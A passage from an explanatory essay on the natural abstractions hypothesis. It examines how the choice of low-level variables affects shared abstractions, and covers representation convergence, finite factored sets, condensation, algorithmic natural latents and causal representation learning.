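Both descriptions are local and identify the same 91 states. Labelled pieces suit the block better, but fixed cells can suit a gas better. When gas can flow in and out of a container, any large cell reveals the number of molecules per litre, which Wentworth includes in the natural latent. A list with one variable per labelled molecule fixes the number of molecules in advance. In Wentworth's examples, patches of a gear move with the metal, while gas molecules pass in and out of the chunks. Choosing patches this way is usually sensible, but it requires knowing what is solid and what flows.

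### Patches that nobody can read

The invariance proof covers every invertible recoding of a patch, including those that nobody could undo in practice. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, which rearranges a set of values and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. (Cryptographers have plausible candidates but haven't proved that any exist.) The output contains all the information in the input, but someone who has only the output can't use it.

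Suppose each patch of a gear has a 100-bit state, and we apply a function of this kind to the state of every patch. Each patch still determines the rotation speed, and the speed is as natural a latent as before. But someone testing a billion inputs per second could need about 40 trillion years to work out the speed from one patch by trial and error.

Jenner and colleagues consider this a gap in the theory because people who hope that minds share abstractions usually mean that translating between them would be fairly easy. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem leaves the same gap. It guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but the function might take longer than the age of the universe to compute. Some researchers have developed versions of information theory that account for limited computing power. Jenner and colleagues thought that the program's results might mostly carry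 over to such a theory, but that this could also take a lot of new work and important changes.

Wentworth agreed completely that his results ignored how minds encode abstractions. He said that question had been his main project for the past month and would probably remain so in the near future.

A defender of patches could object that scrambling them would make the laws of physics extremely complicated. To predict a scrambled patch's next state, we would have to unscramble it and its neighbours, apply the ordinary laws and scramble the result again. This is a good reason to reject scrambled patches, but it depends on the simplicity of the laws rather than their locality, because the scrambled laws are exactly as local as the ordinary ones.

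## The view that observers supply the variables

Observers get their low-level variables from senses and instruments, such as eyes, ears and thermometers, which measure only particular quantities. Their needs determine which of these quantities they pay attention to. If observers supply the variables, nobody has to show that one set is physically privileged. But observers with different senses or needs may supply different sets, which is a problem because natural abstractions are meant to be what different minds have in common.

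### Caring about one molecule

Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, put this problem to Wentworth in 2024, using the example of a box of gas. Soto suggested that people find pressure useful because they are large and care about large-scale patterns. An agent that cared about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for pressure.

Wentworth disagreed. Suppose the agent measures the gas now and wants to predict where the molecule will be later. Pressure, volume and temperature summarize nearly everything the agent can learn from the measurement about the later state of the whole gas, which includes the molecule's position. So they are also enough for predicting the position. An agent that wanted a very fine detail of the position could only guess, and would need no abstraction.

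Soto replied that knowing the pressure doesn't help anyone find a particular molecule, because the molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the box whatever the pressure is. Wentworth answered that agents can't freely choose what to track, because their senses limit which states they can distinguish, and after that they can only throw information away.

Both have a point. A summary that is good enough for the whole gas is good enough for every part of it, but someone interested in one part may need less. The agent needs only the size and shape of the box to predict the molecule's position, and only the temperature to predict its speed. So Soto is right that this agent can ignore pressure, and Wentworth's argument is really that no other quantity would do better.

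Whether pressure, volume and temperature are the only useful abstractions of a gas depends on how far ahead the agent looks. A molecule of air collides several billion times a second, and each collision multiplies an error in its position by a few hundred. An observer who knew every position to within a billionth of a molecule's width would lose track of the exact paths after about four collisions. But a molecule in still air wanders slowly, so someone who saw which end of a ten-centimetre box it started from could guess its position better than chance for about a minute. For an agent able to pick out that molecule, the end it started from would be a useful abstraction that pressure, volume and temperature leave out.

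Soto eventually restated the position in terms of everything an observer can distinguish. Natural abstractions summarize that information, so an observer with different senses could end up with different abstractions. Wentworth agreed.

Wentworth hopes to use natural abstractions to find concepts inside AI systems. Soto then worried that a system with a goal about tiny molecular patterns might have reshaped its concepts to suit that goal. Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. If players find out how to win a game only near the end, they do best by gathering resources and information that would help with almost any winning condition. Agents shaped by such problems would learn many abstractions and could pick up others when needed. He expected that people could understand the molecular patterns too, if they paid attention to them.

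Soto found this plausible. People can't see infrared light, but they have built thermal cameras, and agents that keep extending their senses might eventually be able to distinguish much the same things. Soto still wanted quantitative arguments for this, and concluded that abstractions depend on the observer in principle, though perhaps not much in practice. A commenter replied that Wentworth's game explains why agents would share the concepts they need as means to other things, but that an agent with a strange final goal might need extra concepts to describe that goal. Outsiders who didn't know the goal could find those concepts very hard to work out.

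### Harwood's pixel game

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood argued that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. A learner with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", however long it explores, and someone who has never come across a laptop won't have the concept "laptop". Defenders of natural abstraction wouldn't count these cases as counterexamples, so they must be assuming similar senses and similar surroundings.

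Harwood added two more conditions using a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. The player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could list what to do at every pixel without any concept of a half, but one that has to be short would do better to use "top half" and "bottom half", so the constraints on a mind affect its abstractions.

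An observer's goals also affect which concepts it forms. Suppose a second player with the same limited memory scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central four-by-four square. Harwood expects it to form the concepts "rim" and "middle" but not "top half". He argues that once the hypothesis requires similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds form identical abstractions.

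The game is less of a problem for natural latents than for the general hypothesis. If the pixels on the starting board are independent, knowing one doesn't help you guess another, and the only natural latent is a constant. The halves and the rim come from the scoring rules. A commenter replied to Harwood that this changes when both players use the same board, because each then has to predict the other.

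In a simpler version, a coin toss decides which of the two plays, and an observer sees only the finished board. Eighteen of the 36 pixels end up a different colour depending on who played, nine on the left side and nine on the right. We can therefore identify the player from either side, and once we know the player, seeing one side gives us no further information about the other. The player's identity is an exact natural latent, even for an observer who doesn't care about either score.

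Wentworth replied that of the four conditions, the hypothesis requires only a mostly shared environment. Very different senses make convergence harder, but capable agents can overcome this, as people did when they learned to use infrared and radio. He said that if agents with different goals or constraints didn't converge, that would be one of the standard ways to refute the hypothesis, provided their situation rewarded general-purpose abilities and they had acquired them. Harwood said this cleared up a lot.

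The proviso matters because, without an independent measure of general ability, a defender could dismiss any mind that fails to converge as not capable enough. Wentworth also expects the natural abstractions in an environment to form a discrete set, of which weaker agents use only some. This claim is easier to test. Jenner and colleagues illustrate it with the gear, whose rotation speed and temperature should both be natural abstractions while weighted sums of the two should not, but they add that no theorem shows this. A latent made up of the speed and the temperature contains the same information as one made up of their sum and difference (in some fixed units), so if either satisfies the definition of a natural latent, both do.

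We can prove part of what Wentworth says about senses. Suppose Bob's view of each patch is a blurred or colourless version of Alice's. Alice can then read off each of her patches anything Bob can read off each of his. So every redund over his observations is also a redund over hers, and any mediator she uses must determine that redund.

For example, suppose a bicycle is equally likely to be white, black, red or green, and that red and green look the same shade of grey through Bob's camera. Alice's latent is the colour, which has two bits of entropy. Bob's latent is white, black or grey, which has 1.5 bits. Alice can work out Bob's latent from hers, but Bob can't tell whether a bicycle that looks grey is red or green. The proof doesn't apply when each observer misses something the other notices, as when one sees colours and the other feels heat.

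### From patches of metal to observables

In his early posts and his Topos Institute slides, Wentworth used parts of physical systems, such as patches of metal, as his variables. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell start instead from what agents observe. A variable X1 could still be a physical patch, but it could also be everything an agent sees in a morning or a column in a spreadsheet.

The program still includes arguments from physics. *The Plan*, a 2025 update on the research, divides the work into a "territory-first" part and a "mind-first" part. The main territory-first example is again the chaotic motion of a gas. The argument requires nothing of the observer except some uncertainty about this motion, which even a superintelligence would have.

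Wentworth remarks that an agent's senses wouldn't normally blend distant patches. This connects the two approaches because, if he is right, an observer's variables would roughly follow the physical ones.

This describes eyes fairly well. A lens sends light from different directions to different receptors, so neighbouring receptors receive light from neighbouring parts of the scene. But when two people talk at once, each eardrum receives the sum of both voices in slightly different proportions, much like Spirtes's variables C and D. A nose also mixes smells from all over a room. Most people can still follow one of two speakers, so the brain must undo some of the mixing. This gives some support to the idea that minds find the same sources, but it also means that the senses don't always provide the right variables directly.

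Even the eye's variables don't correspond to fixed patches of the world, because each receptor receives light from a different place whenever the eye moves. To treat a cup as the same cup before and after a glance, the brain has to work out which receptors now correspond to it. This is like the choice between fixed cells and labelled pieces of a moving block, except that the observer's movements add to the problem.

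### How much do Alice and Bob have to share?

The translation theorem applies only if Alice and Bob divide what they observe into X1 and X2 in the same way. That could amount to assuming some of the convergence the theorem is supposed to explain, because an agent that divides the world differently might never arrive at those variables.

The best defence of this view is that observers don't have to share much. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents, Alice and Bob, agree on only one pair of observables, X1 and X2, and let them disagree about everything else. Bob's predictions for X1 and X2 have to match Alice's, and his latent has to make the two variables independent, but an outsider could check both conditions even if Bob had no concept of either variable. The pair can also be crude. Two agents watching the same video feed could use "Monday's recording" and "Tuesday's recording" without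 sharing any concept of a tree or a pencil.

But the guarantee is less specific when the two variables are this coarse. If Monday's and Tuesday's recordings have a natural latent, it includes everything that both recordings reveal and that stays the same, such as the layout of the street, the neighbours' faces and what pencils are made of. By the theorem, Bob's full explanation of what connects the two days determines Alice's, but this doesn't imply that he has a separate concept of a pencil.

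Suppose the two recordings share only whether the neighbour's cat is black and whether the front door is red. Bob could store whether the cat is black and whether the two answers match, just as Miller's speaker talks about Minnesotan weather. His latent would satisfy all the conditions, but "the door is red" wouldn't be one of his basic concepts. Jenner and colleagues had already raised this problem with the earlier definitions, which pick out all the redundant information at once without dividing it into separate abstractions.

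To isolate what pencils have in common, we would need a more specific pair, such as two large boxes of pencils from different shops. But someone has to recognize pencils to choose that pair, which is the circularity in the genome and pencil examples. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* had a similar worry and suggested thermodynamics as a better model. The founders of thermodynamics started by noticing that heat moves things and only later arrived at entropy, whereas natural abstraction research often starts by knowing that there are dogs.

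The defence therefore works well for large, lasting features of a place and badly for kinds of thing that are scattered around the world. Minds might learn the scattered kinds in stages, first dividing their observations by time and place, then using the latents they find to choose more specific pairs. This seems a reasonable guess about how children learn, but no theorem shows that two minds learning this way would keep choosing the same pairs.

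### What it costs to learn an abstraction

These theorems don't describe learning, because their agents already know the joint distribution. Vanessa Kosoy, who studies AI alignment using learning theory, considers this a major gap. In her comment on the paper by Jenner and colleagues, she argued that a claim about what all minds learn should come with an account of which abstractions they can learn, from how many examples and with how much computation. In an earlier exchange, she asked Wentworth to show that a learner who assumes his kind of structure learns efficiently, and that it would lose this advantage if any of the parts he considers important were removed.

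A textbook result shows how much assumptions can help a learner. Suppose one of N possible concepts is correct, and the learner picks any concept that fits all the examples so far. It needs at most 10 × (ln N + ln 20) examples to have a 95 per cent chance of picking a concept that is wrong no more than 10 per cent of the time. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, which can be sorted into two groups in about 2 to the power of a million ways. The formula then gives a bound of about seven million examples, which is useless because there are only about a million different cases. If the learner considers only concepts that join features with "and", such as "hot and not rainy", N falls to about 3.5 billion and 250 examples are enough.

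However, which concepts count as simple depends on the features. "Rainy" is a single feature in our vocabulary, but in Miller's it means "either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan". Because that definition needs an "or", a learner that can only combine features with "and" could not learn the concept from Miller's features.

A learner that favours no particular set of features can need many more examples. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that if rotating the features into mixtures makes no difference to a learner, the number of examples it needs can grow at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. For some learners that use the original features, it grows only with the logarithm of that number. So Kosoy's question also bears on the choice of variables. If certain variables let minds learn from far fewer examples in our world, minds would have a reason to use them even if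 their senses differed.

Wentworth thought Kosoy was asking the wrong question. A concept can be easy to learn without being one that many minds would learn, and even if Wentworth's abstractions were hard to learn in general, the particular ones that occur in our world might still be widely shared. He wanted to know whether a wide variety of minds find such abstractions useful, and he accepted that nobody had settled this. He expected experiments with a tool for measuring abstractions to answer the question, and proofs to follow soon after.

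Kosoy then asked how to state that claim rigorously for a particular learner. The 2025 theorem doesn't answer this, since it applies only after both agents have finished learning. Kosoy informally conjectures that two agents in the same universe with access to similar information will eventually reach similar beliefs, if their hypotheses describe the whole universe, including themselves. She says the conjecture fails for agents that treat themselves as separate from the world, because their different points of view give them different biases. She also notes that agreeing about the world wouldn't be enough for natural abstractions, because the agents could still organize their beliefs differently.

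### Do different learners converge?

Wentworth and Lorell treat convergence as something we already observe and need to explain. For example, engineers can often combine parts of separately trained neural networks, which would be surprising if the networks represented the world in unrelated ways. Wentworth and Lorell also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

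Huh and colleagues gave pairs of networks the same inputs and checked whether the inputs that one network represented as most similar, its nearest neighbours, were also nearest neighbours in the other. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks tended to agree more with each other. The team then compared vision networks given pictures with language models given the captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, so more than eight in ten neighbours still differed. Chance would give about 0.01, with ten neighbours among roughly a thousand items. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference.

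Huh and colleagues' theoretical explanation assumes that every learner's observations divide the world into the same events, much as the translation theorem assumes a shared split. They model the world as a series of events and each observation as an invertible function of an event. Different learners can then recover the same statistics about which events occur together, for the same reason that recoding each patch separately leaves mutual information unchanged. But invertibility requires a caption to contain everything in the picture, which captions never do. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for invertible observations.

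Later work has both strengthened and weakened the case. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, studied text encoders, which turn a passage into a list of numbers. They trained a translator between two encoders without giving it any matching pairs of lists. For some encoders, the translated lists had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The result is impressive, but all the encoders took human text as input.

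Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size can inflate the usual scores for how similar its representations are to another network's. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the representations disappeared. Different networks still placed the same inputs near each other, even across pictures and text, but the distances between inputs did not match.

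Networks can also make nearly the same predictions on familiar data but differ elsewhere. In a 2019 study that Jenner and colleagues cite against strong convergence, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the same pretrained language model to judge whether one sentence implies another. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. But on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. In another study that Jenner and colleagues cite, small networks learned a mathematical task using different representations even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

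Shared training data probably explains much of the convergence that does occur. Nearly all these networks learned from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write. More varied data would help, but even satellite images and medical scans come from instruments people designed to record what interested them.

Networks of the same type also start with practically the same low-level variables. Vision networks generally receive a grid of pixels, and language models receive a sequence of word fragments. Agreement within a type therefore can't show that the choice of variables is unimportant. Comparing pictures with captions is a better test because the formats differ, but the agreement there was modest. Some of it may also come from the people who wrote the captions, who had already turned the pictures into human concepts.

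Animals provide evidence that doesn't depend on human data. Jenner and colleagues quote a short review in which Jan Kirchner notes that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines or edges at particular angles. Brains arrange these neurons differently, and only some species group them into pinwheel patterns. But all these animals have eyes that separate light by direction, so they too start with similar variables. Detecting an edge is also very different from having a concept like "pencil".

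For higher-level concepts, a commenter on Harwood's post pointed to people who are deaf and blind. Some have learned to understand speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and throat, a method called Tadoma, and can discuss the same things as people who see and hear. This is good evidence that very different inputs can lead to the same concepts. But these learners have human brains, and their teachers already had the concepts. A more direct test of variable choice would be to train similar networks on the same scenes, without captions or other human labels, through sensors that mix distant patches in different ways, and check whether the networks still form the same concepts.

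## Proposals to derive the variables or start from something else

Anyone who appeals to locality or to the senses has to supply the variables before the calculation starts. Other researchers have tried to derive the variables, or to start from something else, such as a bare set of states or a long string of bits.

### Finite factored sets

Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts from a finite set of states without choosing any variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), he treats every partition of the set as a variable. A partition sorts the states into groups so that each state belongs to exactly one group. For example, if a coin lands heads or tails and a written record says H or T, there are four possible states. We can sort them by how the coin landed, by the letter in the record, or by whether the record is correct, and all three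 partitions count equally as variables.

A factorization, in Garrabrant's sense, is a set of partitions, which he calls factors. However we pick one group from each factor, exactly one state must belong to all the groups we picked. This definition doesn't use probabilities, although elsewhere "factorization" means writing a joint distribution as a product. Any two of the coin, the record and the record's correctness form a factorization of the four states. All three together don't, because no state has heads, an "H" in the record and a mistake. The number of possible factorizations grows quickly, from 61 for six states to 1,681 for eight.

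Once we have chosen a factorization, three definitions follow:

1. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it.
2. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
3. X comes before Y if the history of Y contains every factor in the history of X, and strictly before if it also contains at least one more.

Suppose the factors are the coin and whether the record is correct. The coin's history contains only the coin, while the record's history contains both factors, because we need both to work out what the clerk wrote. So the coin comes strictly before the record.

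Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. Variables that share no factor are independent under any such distribution, and if they share one, some such distribution makes them dependent. The full theorem also covers conditional independence, which needs a more careful definition of history. Two dice are independent, but once we know they add up to seven, either one determines the other, so each die's conditional history includes both dice.

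### Inferring which came first

This theorem lets us infer order from independence. Suppose the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and the clerk makes a mistake one time in ten whichever way it lands.

| Coin | Record | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | H | 0.72 |
| Heads | T | 0.08 |
| Tails | T | 0.18 |
| Tails | H | 0.02 |

If our list of variables contains only the coin and the record, we can't tell from the probabilities which came first, because an arrow in either direction fits them perfectly. Garrabrant's method also includes a variable for whether the two differ. This variable is independent of the coin but not of the record, since an "H" is wrong about 3 per cent of the time and a "T" about 31 per cent.

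We can now infer the order without knowing the factors:

1. The coin and the correctness of the record are independent. If this isn't a coincidence, their histories have no factor in common.
2. Anyone who knows the record and whether it is correct can work out the coin. Every factor in the coin's history must therefore be in the history of the record or of its correctness. Step 1 rules out the latter, so the record's history contains the whole of the coin's.
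3. Anyone who knows the coin and the record can work out whether the record is correct. By the same reasoning, the record's history also contains the whole history of its correctness. That history isn't empty, because correctness varies, and it contains nothing from the coin's history.

The record's history is therefore strictly larger than the coin's, so the coin came first.

The condition about coincidence matters because, with a fair coin, the record would also be independent of its correctness, and the same argument would put the record before the coin. No factored set fits both conclusions, so at least one of the independences would have to result from the coin being exactly fair. A real clerk might also misread tails slightly more often than heads, and then the first step would fail.

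In *Factored space models* (2024), Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues develop this approach into an alternative to causal graphs. They point out that causal graphs work well when we already know the relevant variables and these are all at the same level of abstraction. Total cholesterol, Spirtes's example, is hard to put in a graph with LDL and HDL because it is their sum, so nobody could change it while holding both fixed. In a factored space, total cholesterol is another function of the state, and its history combines the histories of LDL and HDL.

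Finite factored sets largely remove the fixed list of variables, but they don't provide the variables that natural latents need. The method treats its factors as independent, so no information is redundant between them. For the biased coin, the preferred factors are the coin and the correctness of the record, which share no information. To recover a natural latent, we would have to go back to the coin and the record, and the theory gives no reason to pick those two from the 15 partitions of four states. In a gear, the factors might be random disturbances at many different places and times. Each patch would depend on many of them, but so would any bizarre mixture of patches.

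### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat, who co-wrote *Factored space models*, still starts from a list of variables but looks for many latents at once. His theory, condensation, describes how to organize information so that someone can answer questions about a few variables without reading everything.

Demski (2025) explains condensation by imagining an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose tags include any of them. The aim is to minimize how much text the clerk fetches. For example, notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations. Putting the equations in a third notebook with both tags lets the clerk fetch them once, instead of twice, for a visitor who asks about both subjects.

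In the probabilistic version, the answers to the questions are the given variables X1, ..., Xn, and the notebooks are latents. Each group of given variables can have one latent, which is constant if no information needs to be stored for that group specifically. The latents whose groups include Xi must together determine Xi. The score for a question about several given variables is the total entropy of all the latents that contribute to any of them, with each latent's entropy conditioned on the more widely shared latents above it. This score can't be less than the joint entropy of the variables in the question. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every possible question.

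Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin chooses animals or tools as a topic, and then each of three words is independently one of two from that topic, either "cat" or "dog", or else "hammer" or "saw". Each word has two bits of entropy, but one of those bits is the topic. We can compare the cost in bits of three ways to store the words:

| Storage | Question about one word | About two words | About all three |
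|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one file | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The topic in a shared file, the rest separately | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Ordinary compression is judged only by the last column, so nothing favors the shared topic over one large file. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) describes the difference as local relevance, meaning that answering a typical question requires only a small part of the stored information.

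Condensation also handles the siblings' genomes, which had no natural latent. One latent holds what all humans share and contributes to every genome, while another holds the siblings' rare mutation and contributes only to their genomes.

### When two condensations agree

Eisenstat's main theorem compares two condensations of the same given variables. If both are perfect, the latents that contribute to the whole of any group of variables carry the same information in both. Individual latents can still differ. In the example, the file for the first word could contain the word itself or only whether it comes first alphabetically within its topic. Either one, combined with the topic, gives the same information. A more general version limits how much two imperfect condensations can differ.

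But perfect condensation is rare. For two given variables, it exists exactly when an exact natural latent does, so it is impossible for a coin and an unreliable record of it. It can also fail without noise, as in the earlier example of two fair coins and a third variable for whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so there is nothing to put in a file shared by only two of them. If we store the three separately, answering a question about all of them requires reading three bits, although their joint entropy is only two bits. If we store the two coins in a file for all three variables, answering a question about one variable requires reading two bits instead of one.

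*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) weakens the requirement that a single observation reveal every latent that contributes to it. In one example, the latents are the biases of several dice, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two of them. One sum isn't enough to work out a die's bias, but many sums together are. Eisenstat expects two good condensations of this kind to have matching latents, provided the latents contribute to sufficiently different sets of observations. He says he would like less artificial examples.

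Familiar scenes can violate that proviso. To know the approximate shape of a tree, we might have to look at its largest branch. The latent for the tree then overlaps with the latent for the branch, and it isn't clear how to divide the information between them. Eisenstat sees reasons to doubt that the colours at different points of a visual scene will have an almost perfect condensation.

His example of a random walk shows what might remain in such cases. Someone steps forwards or backwards at random, and we store the walker's position at one moment near the middle of the walk, then at one moment in each half, and so on. Another observer could pick different moments. The two sets of positions don't match one to one, but each position in one set is nearly determined by a few positions in the other. So two observers who are given all the same variables may still share only a loose family of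 concepts.

### The given variables

Demski says Eisenstat avoided calling the given variables "observables" because splitting observations into variables is "already putting a conceptual frame on them". Demski prefers to treat the variables as questions we want to answer. They can also be concepts we already have, which would let a mind build new concepts on top of old ones.

This explains where the variables come from, but they are still an assumption. The states can be unstructured, but the theorem compares only condensations of the same given variables, so two observers with different questions can end up with different latents. This may suit Eisenstat, who reportedly finds Wentworth's theory too objective and is more interested in what agents have in common. Demski notes that the mathematics doesn't reflect this view, because in favourable cases there is one correct set of latents. However,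 that set is correct only for the chosen questions.

Kirchner's experiments show how much the choice of variables can matter. He used the condensation score to compare ways of extracting concepts from the internal activity of small language models, with the positions of words in short passages as the given variables. On the openings of children's stories, where "once upon a time" always occupies the same positions, some methods found shared concepts that reduced the number of bits needed. On random passages of web text, every method came within about a tenth of a bit of storing each word separately. Kirchner attributes this to using positions as variables, since the fifth word of one random passage has no particular relation to the fifth word of another, and suggests that grammatical units might work better. He hasn't yet tested whether two high-scoring sets of concepts agree, which is what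 the theorem is about.

### Programs and strings

Natural latents can also be defined without a probability distribution. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell replace random variables with specific bit strings, and entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string. The Solomonoff inductor of the title is an idealized reasoner that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones.

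Imagine a hundred copies of a book, each with its own random misprints. The shortest description of the whole collection contains the correct text once, followed by a list of misprints for each copy. The shortest description of a single copy also contains the correct text, followed by that copy's misprints. The correct text therefore meets both conditions for a natural latent:

- **Mediation.** The latent and a separate remainder for each string reproduce all the strings, and their total length is close to the minimum.
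- **Redundancy.** For each string, the latent and some remainder reproduce that string alone, and their total length is close to the minimum for that string.

The main theorem carries over. A short program can compute any string that meets the redundancy condition from any string that meets the mediation condition, so two natural latents over the same data are nearly equivalent. One advantage is that two minds need only the same data and no longer have to agree on any probabilities.

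They also need the same machine, because the length of a program depends on the language. A standard result is that switching from one universal language to another lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of an interpreter for the old language. An interpreter of 10,000 bits matters little for a book of several million bits, but it is far longer than most descriptions of a drink. There is no limit on how long an interpreter can be, and for any string we can invent a language that prints it with a one-bit program. Goodman's problem therefore recurs in the choice of language, because we can build "grue" into one.

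Wentworth and Lorell imagine a customer in a bar who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". They want to explain why the bartender understands which drinks count as the same kind. They treat the customer and the bartender as inductors, who each look for a way to group the drinks so that those in each group have a natural latent and different groups share no information. At most one such grouping exists. This improves on the examples that started with a collection of pencils or human genomes, because nobody has to sort the drinks beforehand.

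*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* assumes that both inductors already divide the world into individual drinks, and calls this "our most egregious simplification of the problem". Different kinds of drink also have a lot in common, such as being liquids in containers. Wentworth and Lorell handle this by letting the inductors take shared background knowledge for granted. They guess that natural latents organize most of that knowledge too.

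The size of the strings causes another difficulty. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers random bits of which 70 per cent are ones. A thousand of these compress to about 881 bits, but storing each in its own string takes at least a thousand, because a string can't be a fraction of a bit long. We could leave out the 70 per cent figure, or store the bits in groups and read a whole group to answer a question about one bit. The pattern we find therefore depends on how finely we divide the data.

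Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. In the earlier example of scrambled patches, a short program can undo the scrambling by trying every possible input. This theory therefore treats a patch and its scrambled version as nearly equivalent, even if the program would take trillions of years to run.

### Recovering hidden causes

Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, addresses the choice of variables directly. It usually assumes that an observation X, such as an image, equals f(Z), where Z is a list of hidden variables and f is an unknown function that loses no information. The aim is to recover Z from X, so the pixels don't have to be the right variables.

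The distribution of X isn't enough for this. Suppose Z1 and Z2 are independent normal variables with variance 1. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent normal variables with variance 1. If we adjust f to match, either pair produces the same observations. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen pointed out in 1999 that the Darmois construction provides many more alternatives once f can be nonlinear.

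Researchers therefore add assumptions. If f only adds the variables together in fixed proportions, and at most one of them has a normal distribution, we can recover them up to their order and scale. This is how a computer can separate two voices recorded by two microphones.

Another approach compares several environments in which the hidden variables have different distributions but f stays the same. Suppose f is linear and the variance of Z1 rises to 4 in a second environment. The sum and difference of Z1 and Z2 now have a correlation of 0.6, so we can rule them out. Apart from changes of order and scale, only Z1 and Z2 are independent in both environments. An intervention on a single hidden variable can create such a second environment.

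Recent work allows much more complicated mixing. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) lets f be any smooth function with a smooth inverse and makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. It studies when the differences between classes of observations, such as images of birds and of other things, are enough to identify the hidden concepts. Each class affects only some of the concepts. For example, aeroplanes and birds both have wings, but only birds have feathers, so comparing the two could help separate these concepts. In the model, wings and feathers are independent once we know whether something is a bird.

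In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024), Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues reduce the data needed by recovering only the concepts of interest. They represent a concept as one or a few directions in the space of hidden variables. To recover n concepts, they need only n + 2 sets of data that differ in those concepts. With ten concepts, 12 sets would be enough even if there were a thousand hidden variables.

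These methods seem to me the best answer so far to redescriptions of the observations. If f can be any smooth invertible function, any smooth and invertible mixing of the pixels leaves the hidden variables the same. But the results now depend on the environments. Suppose two independent particles are in a box. In the second environment, somebody shakes the box, moving both particles by the same random amount. Their positions become correlated, while their sum and difference remain independent, so the method would recover the centre of mass and the separation. If the second environment had instead changed one particle's variance, the method would have recovered the positions. And if the environments are classes such as "bird", someone must already have that concept to label them.

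In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2025) instead assume that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. They express this as a condition on the derivatives of f. In the strictest case, each observed quantity depends on only one concept, so the result again depends on how we describe the observations. If a separate sensor measures each of two particles' positions, the condition selects the positions, but if we replace the two readings with their sum and difference, it selects the centre of mass and the separation.

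### The coin and a perfect record

The simplest case in the objection was a fair coin toss and a perfect record of it, which we can redescribe as the toss and whether the record is correct. The proposals give these results:

| Proposal | Toss and record | Toss and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Finite factored sets | One factor, the toss | One factor, the toss |
| Condensation | One latent, which contributes to both variables | One latent, which contributes only to the toss |
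| Algorithmic natural latents | The full sequence of tosses | Almost nothing |
| Causal representation learning | One hidden bit, the toss | One hidden bit, the toss |

The algorithmic version needs a long series of tosses, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't informative for a single bit. A million fair tosses and a perfect copy are two identical million-bit strings, and the natural latent is the string itself. After the redescription, the second string is a million zeros. A program of a few dozen bits, plus some fixed overhead, can print it, so the two strings share almost no information except their length. The redescription also takes only a very short program, so a preference for simple descriptions wouldn't rule it out.

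Condensation reaches the minimum cost under both descriptions, so its score can't choose between them either.

Finite factored sets and causal representation learning both give the same answer under either description, partly because they no longer distinguish the coin from the record. Only two states are possible, heads with an "H" and tails with a "T", so sorting them by the coin gives the same partition as sorting them by the record. Both methods can show that there is one bit, but we need some other way to tell the coin and the record apart before we can say that the bit is stored in two places.

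## Whether physics singles out one set of variables: the evidence

A law of motion might supply what these methods lack, because it specifies how a system's states change as well as which states are possible. The defence of locality relies on two assumptions. The first is that this extra information is enough to pick out the variables, and the second is that all reasonable choices of variables lead to much the same abstractions. Physicists have studied the first directly, mostly in quantum theory. Evidence about the second comes from simulations and statistical physics.

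### Dividing a quantum system into parts

The simplest quantum system is a qubit, which gives one of two results when measured, such as up or down. Describing ten qubits takes 1,024 complex numbers, one for each combination of results. These numbers form a vector, and the space of all such vectors is the system's Hilbert space. A matrix called the Hamiltonian represents the system's energy and determines how the vector changes over time.

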